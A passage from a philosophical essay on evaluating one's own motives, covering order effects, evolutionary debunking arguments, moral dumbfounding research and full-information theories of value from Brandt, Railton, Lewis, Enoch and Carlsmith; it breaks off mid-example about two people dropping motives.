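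Mongin draws a more limited conclusion from Allais's arguments. He thinks they give good reasons for choosing A and D, so those choices aren't irrational merely because they break the axiom, but they don't show that Savage was irrational to choose A and C. The axiom therefore can't settle whether someone sorting their own motives cares about certainty. They'll have to decide that by looking at other cases, such as what they would give up for a permanent job or how they feel about insurance.

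### Order, wording and the authority of coherence

Reflection is supposed to remove the influence of things that a person considers irrelevant. In 2015 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this by giving moral puzzles to professional philosophers, whose work involves reflection. In one puzzle, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it or pushes a man into its path. The researchers varied the order of the cases and, in another puzzle, whether the wording described people as being saved or as dying. The philosophers' judgements shifted with order and wording at least as much as those of other academics. The effect was no smaller when they were made to wait and encouraged to think about other ways of describing the case, or when they were experts on the issues in question.

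Defenders of reflective equilibrium can reply that the wide version takes background facts like this into account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who knows about order effects can compensate for them. It isn't obvious how they would know how much to compensate, since nobody can feel an order effect happening. But Bob could easily check for one by considering the fund manager before the homeless man on one day and after him on another. If his sentences depend on the order, he shouldn't put much trust in either set.

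Richard Brandt raised a more general worry, that a person's judgements may fit together perfectly and still give us no reason to accept them, like the events in a well-plotted novel. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to discover moral truths this way. It seems less serious for someone who only wants to know what they value, because their judgements are at least evidence about themselves. Rawls said that the method is, "if you wish, a kind of psychology".

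Even so, a person can fairly ask why they should give up something they now prefer because it doesn't fit with the rest. One participant in a LessWrong discussion said that, on reflection, his preferences broke the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. He could use some procedure to make them consistent, but he didn't see why the result would have any authority over what he actually preferred. His opponent answered that reflection changes what people say more than what they want. On this view, someone who says that killing is never acceptable, and then allows it in self-defence, hasn't changed their preferences but had answered too quickly. That is often true, but it doesn't apply to a person who has thought about it for a long time and still wants A and D.

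The usual argument for consistency is that inconsistent people lose money, like the man who lost $2.50 by trading one bet for another. But as Alexander points out, a person who refuses the bets loses nothing. People often say inconsistent things but act cautiously enough not to lose money.

Alexander had doubts about consistency himself. Suppose a stranger demands $5 and threatens unimaginably vast harm if he doesn't get it. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the harm is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability seems to make paying worthwhile. Alexander wouldn't pay. He had to give up the multiplication, the refusal or the demand for consistency, and the demand for consistency seemed to him the weakest. Readers objected that someone whose beliefs conflict must be wrong somewhere. One of them suggested that Alexander was betting that there is a better, consistent rule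 under which he should keep his $5, although nobody has found it yet. Someone who can't reconcile two firmly held motives could reasonably make the same bet and keep both for now.

Another reader thought it silly to value consistency at all. If a judge jails one thief and frees another who did the same thing, people object because they think thieves belong in jail, or because they think thieves don't. The mismatch only makes it easier to show that the judge was wrong about one of them. On this view, Bob should ask what either man deserves rather than change his sentences to make them match. If he can answer that, the sentences will probably match anyway.

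## Tracing where a motive came from

The formula that predicts the prison sentences Bob hands down might include how recently he ate and whether his team won. If Bob finds this out, he'll want to correct for both, and nobody will think him unreasonable. Suppose he then learns that people resent thieves because ancestors who resented thieves kept more of their food. This cause also has nothing to do with what thieves deserve. Yet few people would stop minding theft after learning about it, and it isn't obvious why the first discovery should change Bob's mind and the second shouldn't.

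### The form of the argument

A debunking argument uses the cause of a belief as a reason to trust it less. The philosopher Guy Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form:

- Some process explains why a person believes that p.
- That process doesn't track the truth about p.
- So the person isn't justified in believing that p.

If a woman tosses a coin to decide whether her neighbour is honest, her belief fits this pattern, because the coin would have landed the same way if he were dishonest.

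Most beliefs have some causes that are irrelevant to their truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that doesn't count against relativity. Kahane therefore holds that an irrelevant cause counts against a belief only if nothing else that shaped the belief would have led the person towards the truth. He discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease prompted the ideas, Marx may later have found good reasons for them and held them for those reasons.

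A successful debunking argument shows that a belief lacks support, not that it is false. If the coin led the woman to think her neighbour honest, she shouldn't conclude that he's a crook. Debunking weakens a belief most when the belief rests only on intuition. Someone who thinks that pain is bad in itself usually has no further argument for it, so discrediting the intuition leaves the belief without support.

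Motives aren't beliefs, so the argument doesn't apply to them directly. Take a man who clears his plate even when he's full, a habit he learned from a grandmother who lived through rationing. If he believes it's wrong to leave food, we can point out that he'd believe this whether or not his leftovers made any difference to anyone. If he just feels uneasy leaving food, he hasn't made a claim we could undermine.

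### Trolleys and natural selection

The best-known debunking arguments in ethics concern the runaway trolley. Many people would divert it towards one person to save five, but wouldn't push a man into its path to do so. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, suggests that we evolved a strong aversion to attacking people at close quarters because humans have been doing it for a very long time. Killing someone by remote switch is too recent for us to have evolved a similar reaction.

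The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer said it makes no moral difference that one method of killing was possible a million years ago and the other became possible only in the last two hundred years. He and Greene conclude that we should distrust the intuition against pushing, along with much of deontology. Deontology is the family of views on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results.

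Greene makes a similar argument about charity. Suppose we're unmoved by faraway children only because our ancestors never dealt with anyone far away. He finds it uncomfortable to admit this and still insist that we're perfectly justified in living in luxury while ignoring those children.

Nobody has established these evolutionary stories in detail. Kahane thinks this matters less than it seems, because the debunker only has to show that some such process is likely to have produced the intuition. If the intuition spread by genetic drift (chance changes in how common a gene is), its origin would be even more random.

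Derek Parfit drew a more cautious conclusion from the same kind of explanation. People tend to prefer a severe pain that is already over to a milder one still to come, and it's easy to see why evolution would make them care more about the future. Parfit thought this explanation neither supported nor undermined the preference. It only removed the argument that the preference is probably justified because everybody shares it, since everybody would share it whether or not it was justified. Kahane replies that a belief supported only by intuition is unjustified once that support is removed.

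In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street extended the argument to all our judgements about what is good or worth doing. Creatures that think life is valuable tend to leave more descendants than creatures that cherish death, so selection has enormously influenced what we value. Suppose there are facts about value that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If selection led us towards those facts, we need to explain how, and Street finds the available explanations implausible. If it didn't, our judgements would match the facts only by luck, and we should doubt nearly all of them. She finds that implausible too, and takes the dilemma as a reason to reject the idea that such facts exist.

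### Where the doubt stops

Greene and Singer want to discredit some intuitions but keep a principle of impartial concern for everyone, and Kahane argues that they can't easily do both. An egoist could borrow Greene's argument about faraway children and say how uncomfortable it is to claim, "I give up my comforts for strangers only because evolution happened to make me sensitive to them, but the sacrifice is perfectly justified." If we learn that our sympathy extends to some people and not others by accident, we can make it consistent by caring about everyone or about no one.

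Singer answers that impartial concern gives no reproductive advantage, so it must come from reason. Kahane compares this to telling a man who counts the blades of grass in his garden that his garden isn't special and he should count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no better. Similarly, if evolution discredits our concern for family and friends, extending that concern to everybody doesn't justify it.

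A utilitarian also needs to say what is good for people, and the attitudes behind the usual answers, such as valuing pleasure and freedom from pain, are among the easiest to explain by natural selection. In *Evolution and impartiality*, Kahane (2014) argues against Singer and his co-author Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek that their argument against partiality would also discredit the conviction that suffering is bad, and that the argument fails if they can defend that conviction.

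They might answer that someone with a burnt hand knows directly that the pain is bad, whatever evolution had to do with it. But a mother could say the same about how much her own child matters, which is the kind of partiality they wanted to reject.

Kahane allows that debunking may undermine only some of our judgements, but he expects there to be very many of these, and thinks that whatever survived would look stranger than utilitarianism. Koon (2021), in *The epistemology of evolutionary debunking*, reports serious challenges to the principles about justification that Street and others relied on, and tries to rebuild the debunking argument without those principles.

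Bob's two discoveries differ because he can find out how much hunger affects his sentences by judging the same thief again after lunch, but he can't judge the thief without the influence of evolution. When a cause affects only some of our judgements, we can use the rest to correct for it. If it affects all of them, we have no unaffected judgements to use, and if we blame the cause for just one, we are likely to pick one we already wanted to drop.

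### Missing a fact and having an attitude

Kahane also points out that debunkers in ethics usually assume, without saying so, that there is a truth about value, since a process can't fail to track a truth that doesn't exist. Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, describes moral realism as the view that some moral beliefs are true, and that their truth doesn't consist in anyone's attitudes, even those of an idealised person. On this view, someone can be wrong about kindness, so it makes sense to ask what caused their belief.

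Other people think that values depend on attitudes. On their view, a basic concern for one's children doesn't report any further fact, so it can't misreport one. The philosopher Bernard Williams, who rejected both utilitarianism and realism, would have had no reason to worry about where his intuitions came from. Kahane notes the odd consequence that someone who changes her mind about the nature of value in general might also have to change her mind about whether to push the man in front of the trolley.

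Most of the standards for a genuine value discussed so far concern a person's attitudes, such as what attracts them or which desires they want to be moved by, so a motive's evolutionary origin can't show that it isn't a value by those standards. Watson's standard is more open to an evolutionary challenge because it depends on what the person judges good, and a realist who learned that a judgement was unjustified would have to reconsider it.

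Even so, someone who rejects realism can have good reasons to care about a motive's history. The man who clears his plate may discover that he has always vaguely assumed that someone goes short if he leaves anything, and he can check whether that is true. A woman may notice that she looks down on people with strong regional accents, and realise that she learned this from her father's anxiety about seeming common. She may want to be rid of it at once, but only because she despises snobbery. Someone who saw nothing wrong with snobbery could learn the same history and carry on as before.

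### Wanting to look like someone who likes a challenge

Dai doubted that boredom was a value, and in the same discussion he made a debunking argument against one of his own motives. He asked why he might object to a future in which nobody got bored and everyone could enjoy the same thing over and over. The objection seemed to come from a dislike of things that look too easy. The only explanation he could think of for this dislike was that it probably had to do with signalling, in this case showing other people that he likes a challenge. He didn't want to base his actual preferences on that.

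His explanation might concern the distant past. Perhaps people who enjoyed hard tasks impressed their neighbours and had more children, so that many of us now enjoy hard tasks whether or not anyone is impressed. The philosopher Roger Crisp has similarly suggested that we value accomplishment apart from the pleasure it brings only because early societies that valued it did better. If signalling means only this, a liking for challenge has the same sort of history as love for one's children, and Dai has no special reason to reject it.

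Alternatively, the explanation might lie in Dai's current aims. He may object to an easy future because he wants to seem tough. In that case he has misidentified what he wants, which is a reputation for toughness, and he could have that without the difficulty. This is a much better reason not to include "challenge" in a list of his values.

To find out which explanation is right, Dai could imagine a future in which nobody will ever know whether he found anything hard. If he no longer minds the easy life, he was probably thinking of his audience. If he still minds, his dislike doesn't depend on anyone finding out. The test isn't perfect because, on Byrnes's account, people want an admired person's approval even when that person isn't there. But Dai might endorse wanting this imagined approval, as do many people who try to act as a dead parent would have wanted.

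Dai's evidence for the explanation was also weak. He settled on signalling because he couldn't think of anything else, and signalling explanations are easy to produce. If another man says he would be happy with an easy future, we can suggest that he wants to look unpretentious. Because signalling can explain both answers so easily, it gives us little reason to distrust either.

Yudkowsky's essay *High Challenge* offers another reason to care about challenge. According to *Rationality Reading Group*, a set of summaries of his essays, he argues that making a video game easier doesn't always make it better, because a game has to be fun to play and not just fun to win. People can care about the process of achieving something as well as the result and how it feels, like the chess player who would refuse a button that awarded her a win. This gives Dai a candidate reason that doesn't depend on other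 people's opinions, though it doesn't prove that he values challenge. He could ask himself whether the reason sounds like his own.

### Which of our origins to side with

If Dai rejected every motive that once helped someone to impress others, he might have to give up generosity and music along with challenge. In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, Hanson asks more generally which of the causes that made us we should embrace, and which we should reject as random noise. Our values come from our genes, our culture and what has happened to us, and they work well enough in the situations we usually face. To work out what we'd want in a very strange future, we have to decide which of our past choices and intuitions to treat as errors.

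At one extreme, a person could embrace all of them. If the man in the cafeteria takes cake because it's at the front of the counter, he could decide that he now values cake and choose it from then on. At the other extreme, a person could see themselves as a product of the natural selection of genes and culture, whose core aim is to keep succeeding under that selection. Any trait that won't help their descendants in the long run would then be a mistake. Hanson finds the first extreme hard to accept and can't find a principled stopping point between the two, so he leans towards the second, though he admits it might feel awkward.

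One reader gave Hanson a choice between two futures. In the first, his descendants have become mouse-like animals without human intelligence, and aliens who are fond of them have spread them across the galaxy. In the second, he has far fewer descendants, all of them intelligent, and the aliens confine them to Earth. The first is much more successful in terms of natural selection, but the reader expected Hanson to prefer the second. If he does, he cares what his descendants are like as well as how many there are, and he still has to say which of their qualities matter.

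Another reader thought someone could consistently admit that their values are accidents of biology and upbringing and still apply them to the far future. Hanson himself had allowed, in *On Evolved Values*, that someone might not care much about winning the evolutionary game and might be content to pursue their current values. If our ancestors never aimed at genetic success, as Yudkowsky argued, it's strange to treat it as the aim underneath all the others.

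Hanson's demand for a principle seems too strong for ordinary cases. The woman who gave up her contempt for certain accents didn't need a theory covering every influence on her, because she could judge this one by her other values. His worry is more serious for futures unlike anything people have experienced, where they may not be able to reach a clear judgment from their other values.

### Julie and Mark

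Sometimes a person can't explain a motive at all, but that doesn't necessarily make it a leftover reflex. The standard evidence on such cases is a study of what the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues called moral dumbfounding. Their report, *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), appeared in a Lund University series, though other researchers often describe it as unpublished.

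Interviewers told 31 students at the University of Virginia several stories, including one about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister on holiday in France. They decide to have sex once, use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, and keep it secret, which makes them feel closer. Whenever a student gave a reason why this was wrong, the interviewer argued against it, for instance by pointing out that nobody was harmed. At the start, 20 per cent of the students thought Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong, and by the end 32 per cent did. The rest still condemned them, and many eventually said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". Haidt concluded that people feel immediate revulsion and look for reasons afterwards.

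Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students did have reasons but didn't believe the story. They asked 24 other students to rate how believable its claims were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the pair would keep their secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship wouldn't suffer and 20 for the claim that nothing bad would follow for them or those close to them.

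In a second study, Royzman and colleagues repeated the interview with 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved and never changed their verdict. After the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, the average number of reasons these 21 chose from a list fell from about two to 0.3, and 15 of them at some point agreed that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Although these answers look like dumbfounding, all 21 then said they couldn't believe that the pair would suffer no bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the contradiction to 17 of them, all 17 accepted that they shouldn't have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to answer as if nobody could be harmed.

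The third study looked for people who had no reasons for their verdict. Out of 53 students, 14 believed both that Julie and Mark had caused no harm and that breaking a moral rule for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of those 14 had still said that what the pair did was not OK. In interviews, one of the four changed her verdict and another gave up the rule about harm. A third said he had only been describing what most people think. The fourth saw the conflict but wouldn't or couldn't resolve it, so Royzman and colleagues put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53, or about 2 per cent.

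That figure is a little misleading, because most of the 53 could not have been dumbfounded. Only three or four people condemned the act without any supporting belief, and one of them stayed dumbfounded. The study is good evidence that such people are rare, but four interviews are too few to show what usually happens to them.

*Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of university lecture notes, also criticizes Royzman and colleagues for not testing one of the original predictions. Haidt and his colleagues had predicted more dumbfounding over harmless taboos than over a story with obvious harms, such as a man stealing a drug to save his wife. The notes describe a successful 2017 replication by McHugh and colleagues, although the lecturer wonders whether participants in its online studies were just rushing. According to *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), a doctoral thesis, the original study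 had previously been the only direct evidence for the effect. In 2023 McHugh's group found dumbfounding in China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa. In the Chinese sample, it was most common in response to a story about a woman who eats part of a donated corpse. In the other samples, it was most common in response to the trolley problem.

Dumbfounding therefore probably occurs, but the interview exaggerates it by discouraging people from repeating what they believe. It's also unclear whether disgust explains the verdicts. In the third study, students who felt more disgust were more likely to condemn the pair, but disgust was no longer a statistically significant predictor once the researchers controlled for whether students thought the relationship would suffer.

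A motive can still be a value when the person can't give a reason for it. Some reasons are hard to put into words. Of the students who held that breaking a moral rule is wrong even when it harms nobody, 71 per cent said, when pressed, that bad results follow when people in general break such rules. Every chain of reasons also ends somewhere, and a father who can't say why he wants his daughter to be happy still wants it. If the students would refuse to press a button that removed their aversion to sex with their siblings, they endorse the aversion, even if they couldn't explain it to the interviewer.

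Having a reason doesn't settle the matter either. Royzman and colleagues accept that people may expect harm partly because they already think an act is wrong. A student who says that Julie and Mark will regret it may be sincere, but she may object for another reason. She could ask herself whether she'd still object if she met the pair thirty years later and found them cheerful.

### When to drop a motive because of its cause

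A motive's cause is a good reason to drop it when the cause shows that the motive depends on something the person doesn't believe or an aim they don't want. To apply this rule, the man who clears his plate would first say what he thinks the habit is for. If he finds that he was trying not to deprive anyone, and that nobody goes short, he can leave the potato. If he likes eating the way his grandmother taught him, he may want to keep the habit. He should then apply the same test to a habit he's proud of, such as never being in debt. If both habits came from his grandmother for the same reasons, he needs to identify some other difference between them before he can dismiss one as a relic of rationing and call the other prudence.

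Realists need a stricter version. If someone thinks an intuition reflects a fact about value, and learns that they'd have had it whatever the facts were, they should become less confident in it even if they still endorse it. They should also check whether the opposing intuition has an equally irrelevant cause. If it does, they may end up about as confident as they were at first.

We also need more than endorsement to judge other people. A woman can let her aversion to incest guide her own life even if she can't defend it. But if she wants to punish Julie and Mark, or even think less of them, she owes them a reason, because many people have been just as sure that two men shouldn't live together, and just as unable to explain why.

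The rule works badly when the same cause produced both the motive and the person's opinion of it. A man who grew up in a sect may be devoted to its leader and, on reflection, fully approve of his devotion, because the sect also taught him that doubt is a weakness. Everyone learns their standards from somewhere, so the sect's teaching alone doesn't disqualify his. But the sect also kept him away from people who might have given him a different view, and he can now seek some of them out. He would learn more about whether he values the leader by living elsewhere for a few months and talking at length with people who left than by reflecting further on his own.

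## Asking what a better-informed self would want

The man who grew up in a sect might learn, during his months away, that the leader has been spending the members' savings. He might also learn what a Sunday without prayers is like, which nobody could have described to him. Either discovery could change what he wants. Some philosophers hold that something is good for a person, or is one of their values, because they would want it if they were fully informed.

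*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes two ordinary cases that make the standard attractive. A woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are badly suited and that the marriage would fail. Another person has no desire for pineapple but would love it after one taste. What these people would want with better information is a good guide to what would benefit them, unlike what they want now. In the nineteenth century Henry Sidgwick had suggested looking at what someone would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of getting it. Later philosophers turned this suggestion into definitions, mostly of what is good for a person, so we again have to adapt their accounts to separate values from dispositions.

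### Three definitions

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt tests desires by what he calls cognitive psychotherapy. The person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they matter, without pressure from anyone's approval or moralising. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this process, or if awareness of the facts would produce it. Loeb (1995) quotes his summary of the process as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic".

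Brandt had in mind desires and aversions that began as accidental associations in childhood. Suppose a terrier bites a boy, who then fears all dogs. As an adult, each time he is about to cross the road to avoid the elderly labrador next door, he can remind himself that it has never bitten anyone. If the fear would fade as a result, it fails Brandt's test. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter criticising the theory, argues that this process distinguishes psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones but doesn't show which are rational. The same worry applies if we use the test to identify values, since a craving might survive any number of facts simply because it is hard to shift.

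Brandt's version requires only established facts, as Murphy (1999) points out, while others require full information. Loeb objected that this limit makes a person's good depend on the science of their day. For example, someone in 1910 could have wanted a radium tonic and still wanted it after the most vivid exposure to everything then known about radium.

Peter Railton treats the fully informed self as an adviser. In *Facts and Values* (1986), he defines a person's good as "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he considered his situation with complete and vivid knowledge and made no mistakes in reasoning. We imagine giving a man, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and all the facts about himself, and call the result A+. Then we ask A+ what he would want A to want.

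A person and his better-informed self can need different things. In another paper of the same year, Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. We have to ask what the informed Lonnie would want for the actual one, because the informed Lonnie may not be thirsty himself.

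David Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, and the ideal conditions are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. A person needs an accurate idea of what the thing would be like but doesn't need to know everything else.

Suppose a violin student badly wants to outplay her older brother. Brandt would ask her to picture the facts over and over, including that her brother stopped competing with her years ago and that their mother never preferred him. If she still wanted to outplay him after months of this, her desire would be rational by Brandt's standard.

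Lewis would have her imagine winning in full detail, down to her brother's polite applause and the drive home. If she finds that she still wants to win but would much rather not want to, then outplaying him isn't one of her values.

Railton would consult a version of the student who knows how her life will go. Suppose this adviser knows that without the rivalry with her brother, the student will stop practising at nineteen and miss fifty years of playing quartets with friends. The adviser would want the student to keep wanting to beat him, even though the adviser sees nothing worthwhile in beating him. If the student would have kept practising anyway, the adviser would probably want her to be rid of the rivalry.

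Railton's definition seems the least suitable of the three for listing one's values, because an adviser can recommend a desire merely for its effects. It may still be the best guide to which desires to encourage. Even as an account of a person's good, it needs refinement. Rosati (1995) notes that people might want themselves to want things that are no part of their own good, such as helping strangers when this leaves the helper worse off. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues more broadly that what we could reasonably want ourselves to desire, if fully informed, doesn't match what we ordinarily count as well-being.

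### Comparing whole lives

Rosati calls the fully informed self an Ideal Advisor. One of her two objections to giving it authority is that a person may not care about what their adviser cares about. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, gives the example of someone who freely points out their friends' faults. To understand how much this hurts, the adviser has to empathise with the friends. But if the actual person lacks empathy, they may not care about what the adviser wants. Similarly, if a man hates chocolate, the fact that an imaginary version of him is obsessed with it gives him no reason to order chocolate pie.

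Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's motives include their ideals. Someone who lacks empathy may still wish they were a kinder friend, and so want to have the empathy their adviser has. This seems a good answer for anyone with such an ideal, but it doesn't help with a man who is content to be blunt.

Rosati's other objection is that no such adviser could exist. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is easy because eating one doesn't change what a person likes. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is harder, because each life develops some sensibilities and stifles others. Only a certain sort of person can appreciate each life from the inside. To appreciate both, an adviser would have to change so completely between them that they would have no settled personality from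 which to prefer one.

Sobel had raised a similar problem in 1994 by asking how anyone might build an adviser. Suppose it lives through all of a person's possible lives in turn and remembers them. By the time it reaches the life in which the person has their first kiss at twenty-three, it has already had thousands of kisses, so it can't find out what that one would be like for someone who had never kissed anybody. If we wiped its memory before each life, every first kiss would be new, but we would end up with many separate verdicts, each from someone who knows only one life, and we'd need a way to combine them.

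Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong discussion of Sobel's argument, suggests that the argument works only if the adviser must never make a mistake, a standard nobody applies to other ways of judging. The discussion reports Stephen Campbell's proposal that the adviser compare lives two at a time and award points, which would deal with ties and circular preferences. The ranking would be rough, as anyone's ranking of ice creams is. Another philosopher, Anton Tupa, denies that the adviser has to take up the viewpoint of each life, since it could instead know the facts about what each is like.

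Tupa's suggestion is hard to accept for the pineapple, because the person was supposed to learn something by tasting it. Campbell's suggestion seems more promising. One reader of the discussion imagined Alice spending her only day of life reading a good book and Bob spending his being beaten up by baboons. We can rank those lives without an ideal adviser. Another reader proposed that some lives might have no definite ranking, just as some men are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. If that's right, the theory can still help a nurse decide whether she values Sunday lunch more than a better-paid shift. It may be of little help in deciding whether she should become a nun, because a woman who has spent forty years in a convent and one who has spent them raising children might each be glad of her own life and baffled by the other's.

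Norlin adds that Rosati's arguments don't apply to more modest theories, such as one that defines a person's good as what they would want if they knew everything they are capable of knowing. The violin student could learn from talking to other people who gave up a rivalry, without having to live all their lives.

### Why improve the desires at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch raises a different problem. People who want to know the time keep their watch battery charged because a watch with a weak battery may show the wrong time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, charging the battery would be pointless, since any reading would be correct. Enoch thinks the same is true for anyone who holds that attitudes make things valuable. If nothing is valuable until a person wants it, it is unclear why they should look to what a better-informed self would want rather than what they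 want now.

Subjectivists, who hold that a thing is good for a person because of that person's desires, could answer that idealised desires give more believable results. Enoch replies that a theory needs some justification beyond giving the answers we already wanted. Subjectivists could also point out that people ordinarily try to imagine an option vividly before deciding whether it is worth having. Enoch thinks people do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent truth to get right. He concedes that a subjectivist who openly proposes to revise our ordinary idea of value is in a stronger position.

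Sobel answers that there is something to get right, namely what the option would be like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester would have them cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure they were equally hungry each time, and vary the order. The tester could design all of this without any idea which flavour should win. Similarly, if the woman wants to marry her sweetheart because she imagines long happy evenings, there is a sense in which she wants the marriage she has imagined rather than the one she would get. Informed desires are more truly for their actual objects, and Sobel thinks this gives a subjectivist a reason to trust them more.

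Enoch was not persuaded, and continued the argument in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's answer seems convincing for the ice cream and the marriage, but its implications are less clear when information changes people as well as informing them. Imagine a doctor who has watched two thousand patients die. She has a far more accurate idea of death than she had as a student, and the two-thousandth death upset her much less than the first. She may now see death as it is, or she may have gone numb. We were supposed to use an accurate forecast to decide which of her reactions to trust, but her feelings kept changing after the first fifty deaths, by which time she had all the relevant facts.

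Other subjectivists accept Enoch's challenge and stop idealising. Donald Hubin relies on what a person actually wants for its own sake, and uses information only to work out how to get it. On his view, the woman wanted a happy marriage all along and was mistaken about who could give her one. A man who drinks petrol believing it is gin never wanted petrol. Murphy also defends a theory based on actual desires, and Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, counts Lin among those who think an account of welfare needs no idealisation.

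Hubin's approach avoids inventing a superhuman adviser. Enoch objects that Hubin has to explain why only desires for things in themselves should count, since this is another restriction on the desires people actually have. The violin student, sorting her motives, could use the approach to work out how to get what she already wants for its own sake. But if that includes beating her brother, she still couldn't tell whether that desire is a genuine value.

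### The robot puppy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees ethics as a way of deciding what to do, and doubts that it describes facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. He still finds idealising attractive, because it allows people to be wrong about what matters to them. He imagines a man who cares about the happiness of his new puppy, which is really a simple robot that isn't conscious. If the man knew this, he would stop caring about it in the way he does. We can therefore say he is making a mistake without claiming that there are facts about value independent of what people think.

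Hubin could handle this case too, since the man wanted to make a conscious animal happy and there wasn't one. Carlsmith agrees that the puppy is a fairly simple mistake. But he also wants idealising to deal with cases like these:

- A man is about to buy a grand piano for $10,000. He knows that a malaria charity could save several lives with the money, and if he pictured those lives vividly he would donate it.
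- A man trapped by a boulder will die unless he cuts off his hand. He can't bear to do it, though he would want himself to if he could step back and think dispassionately.
- A woman wants a colleague to fail and suffer, and wishes that she didn't.

None of these people is wrong about a fact. We have to correct the man with the piano by stirring up his feelings and the man under the boulder by calming his. Both corrections seem sensible, but we chose them because we already had a view about what each man should do. The woman has conflicting desires, and we have to decide that her wish not to be cruel outranks her wish for her colleague to suffer.

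Carlsmith contrasts people with a robot whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" in a special slot. We could give that robot any amount of knowledge and intelligence without changing its values, provided we left the slot alone. But we could also learn its values by reading the slot, so we wouldn't need to ask what a better-informed version of it would want. People have no such slot, so we have to use an idealising procedure to determine their values, and we can't choose that procedure on the grounds that it leaves their values unchanged.

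Carlsmith considers whether the facts alone could single out one procedure. The obvious candidate is to give the person full information, but holding all the facts would require something like a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines asking such a version of himself, Galaxy Joe, to describe its favourite world. Galaxy Joe describes complicated patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. The patterns aren't conscious, and the nearest comparison it can offer is abstract jazz. Carlsmith could create that world or a field of happy puppies, and he is inclined towards the puppies. By hypothesis he would change his mind if he became Galaxy Joe, but that doesn't tell him whether he would have gained an insight or gone wrong.

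A smaller example raises the same doubt. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If full information includes reading the novel, her idealised self is an egoist. She may reasonably think she has learned something about the novel but nothing about her values.

We could instead let the person's present attitudes settle the procedure, by using whatever way of reflecting they now trust, but this raises problems. Many people are as unsure about how to reflect as about what they value, and some trust bad methods. If a man's preference is final, nobody can say he is mistaken to favour a way of thinking that closes off every awkward question in the first week. It's also unclear why his opinions about methods should overrule all his other attitudes. If his preferred method implied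 that he should give up his friends, he could sensibly conclude that something was wrong with the method.

That leaves the attitudes the person would have after idealisation, but appealing to those is circular, like saying that the best voting system is the one the best voting system would elect. We could look for a procedure that approves of itself, but too many do. A man brainwashed into maximising paperclips, for example, will approve of the brainwashing. Adding checks doesn't help much. Carlsmith imagines defining his values as whatever ten copies of him would conclude after a thousand years, with another ten copies checking each step, and then asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years.

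Carlsmith concludes that no procedure has a special claim to define a person's values, and that people eventually have to choose which of their possible selves to listen to. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could refuse to follow that self. Carlsmith himself sometimes consults an imaginary ghost version of himself, no cleverer than he is, that can travel anywhere in space and time and see how his actions affect other people. He trusts this ghost more than Galaxy Joe, his idealised self, because he can understand it.

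This seems the right attitude to any single adviser. But if we can dismiss an adviser whose conclusions appal us, the adviser isn't the standard, and we need some other way to decide when being appalled is a good reason to dismiss one. Agreement among many advisers is still useful. Carlsmith expects that hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats. So he can be confident that those pursuits would be mistakes for him, even if the same selves disagree about much else.

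### Where reflection starts and where it ends

Better-informed selves may disagree partly because they started from different places. Dai, who suggested that people might discard boredom or sympathy on reflection, took a person's values to be the ones they would endorse in reflective equilibrium. A reader considered what would happen if people reached this state by repeatedly altering their own minds. The reader would start by strengthening his safeguards against simplifying his values, while Dai would start by weakening his own. They could end up with very different values, even if each approved of every change he had made. The reader added that a stupid person who followed the same procedure would "just end up someplace stupid".

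Dai replied that this could easily happen to people who never altered themselves and only thought. They might start with different intuitions about cases and, more importantly, about what to do when intuitions conflict, such as how much weight to give a simple principle.

An invented example shows how small the initial difference can be. Ann and Ben have the same five motives in the same strengths: dislike of repetition (2), love of a challenge (4), concern for fairness (6), loyalty to friends (8) and the wish that nobody should suffer (12). Each also has a taste for simplicity, and drops the weakest remaining motive if it is weaker than that taste. A shorter list makes the remaining exceptions look untidier, so their taste for simplicity rises by 2 each time they drop a motive.

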